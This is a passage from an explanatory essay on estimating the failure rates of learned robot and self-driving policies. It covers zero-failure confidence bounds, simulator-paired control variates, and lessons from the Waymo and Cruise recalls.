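If a robot completes 20 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A robot that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

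| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the runs are independent draws from deployment conditions. Twenty runs on one wet sheet provide good evidence of how a policy performs on that sheet but little evidence of how it performs on other floors. A success rate also doesn't show how a policy fails, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness.

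An engineer can estimate a policy's real success rate more precisely from a small number of real runs by pairing them with simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs. The engineer then makes 50 real runs and repeats each in the simulator from the same starting position. The robot succeeds in 44 real runs, and the simulator succeeds in 47, including the same 44. The real success rate in the paired runs is therefore 6 percentage points lower than the simulated rate, and the corrected estimate is 95 − 6 = 89%. Its margin of error is about 6.6 points, compared with 9 for the real runs alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 94 real runs.

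Statisticians call this a *control variate*. It removes the simulator's bias, and its benefit depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes agree. If they were unrelated, subtracting one from the other would only add noise.

The method helps least when failures are rare. If the robot and the simulator both succeed in all 20 paired runs, they could still disagree up to 14% of the time, so the upper limit on the real failure rate is no lower than it would be from the real runs alone. Even millions of extra simulated runs can't lower that limit. Lowering it requires either more real runs or an assumption about how wrong the simulator might be.

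### Machines in service

Long use supplies those runs, under conditions that nobody selected. During their three months in service, the ANYmal policies had to cope with added weight and a much stiffer spring. An engineer who allowed for a 20% error in mass would have covered the extra weight. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained for such a change, with anything from 1 kilogram less to 5 kilograms more on the robot's body. Few engineers would have put the stiffer spring, a threefold change in a motor part, into the set, but the policy coped anyway, so success in service doesn't prove that the set contained the real machine.

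Research groups choose which deployments to describe, and they may never publish an account of a robot that failed in its second week. The record for driverless cars is fuller because US regulators require companies to report crashes and safety recalls. That record covers whole systems, which combine learned networks with hand-written rules, so it reflects more than the performance of a trained policy.

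In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path. An uncertainty set that varied only the speed and braking of other vehicles would have missed this case, because every vehicle in it would still have travelled roughly the way it faced. A set in which any vehicle could move in any direction would have included the pickup, but a car designed for that set would hesitate beside every parked truck. It would be more useful to add towed vehicles specifically, but the need for them was much easier to identify after the crash. Waymo had already updated the software by the time it filed a recall for 444 cars in February 2024. The miles driven before the update are weak evidence of how the new version would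 handle the same scene.

The other case happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month because their software could make them pull over after a crash when it would have been safer to stay still.

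The sequence of events was very unusual, but a person under a car after a collision is a foreseeable condition. If the set of post-crash situations had included it, a worst-case rule would clearly have favoured staying still, since that usually only blocks some traffic, while moving can kill someone. An average-case rule could still have favoured pulling over if such cases were rare enough in the simulated crashes and the penalty for injury was too small. It is impossible to tell from the record how often a stationary car would itself have caused harm, by blocking an ambulance or causing another collision, because no comparable fleet was following the other rule on the same streets.
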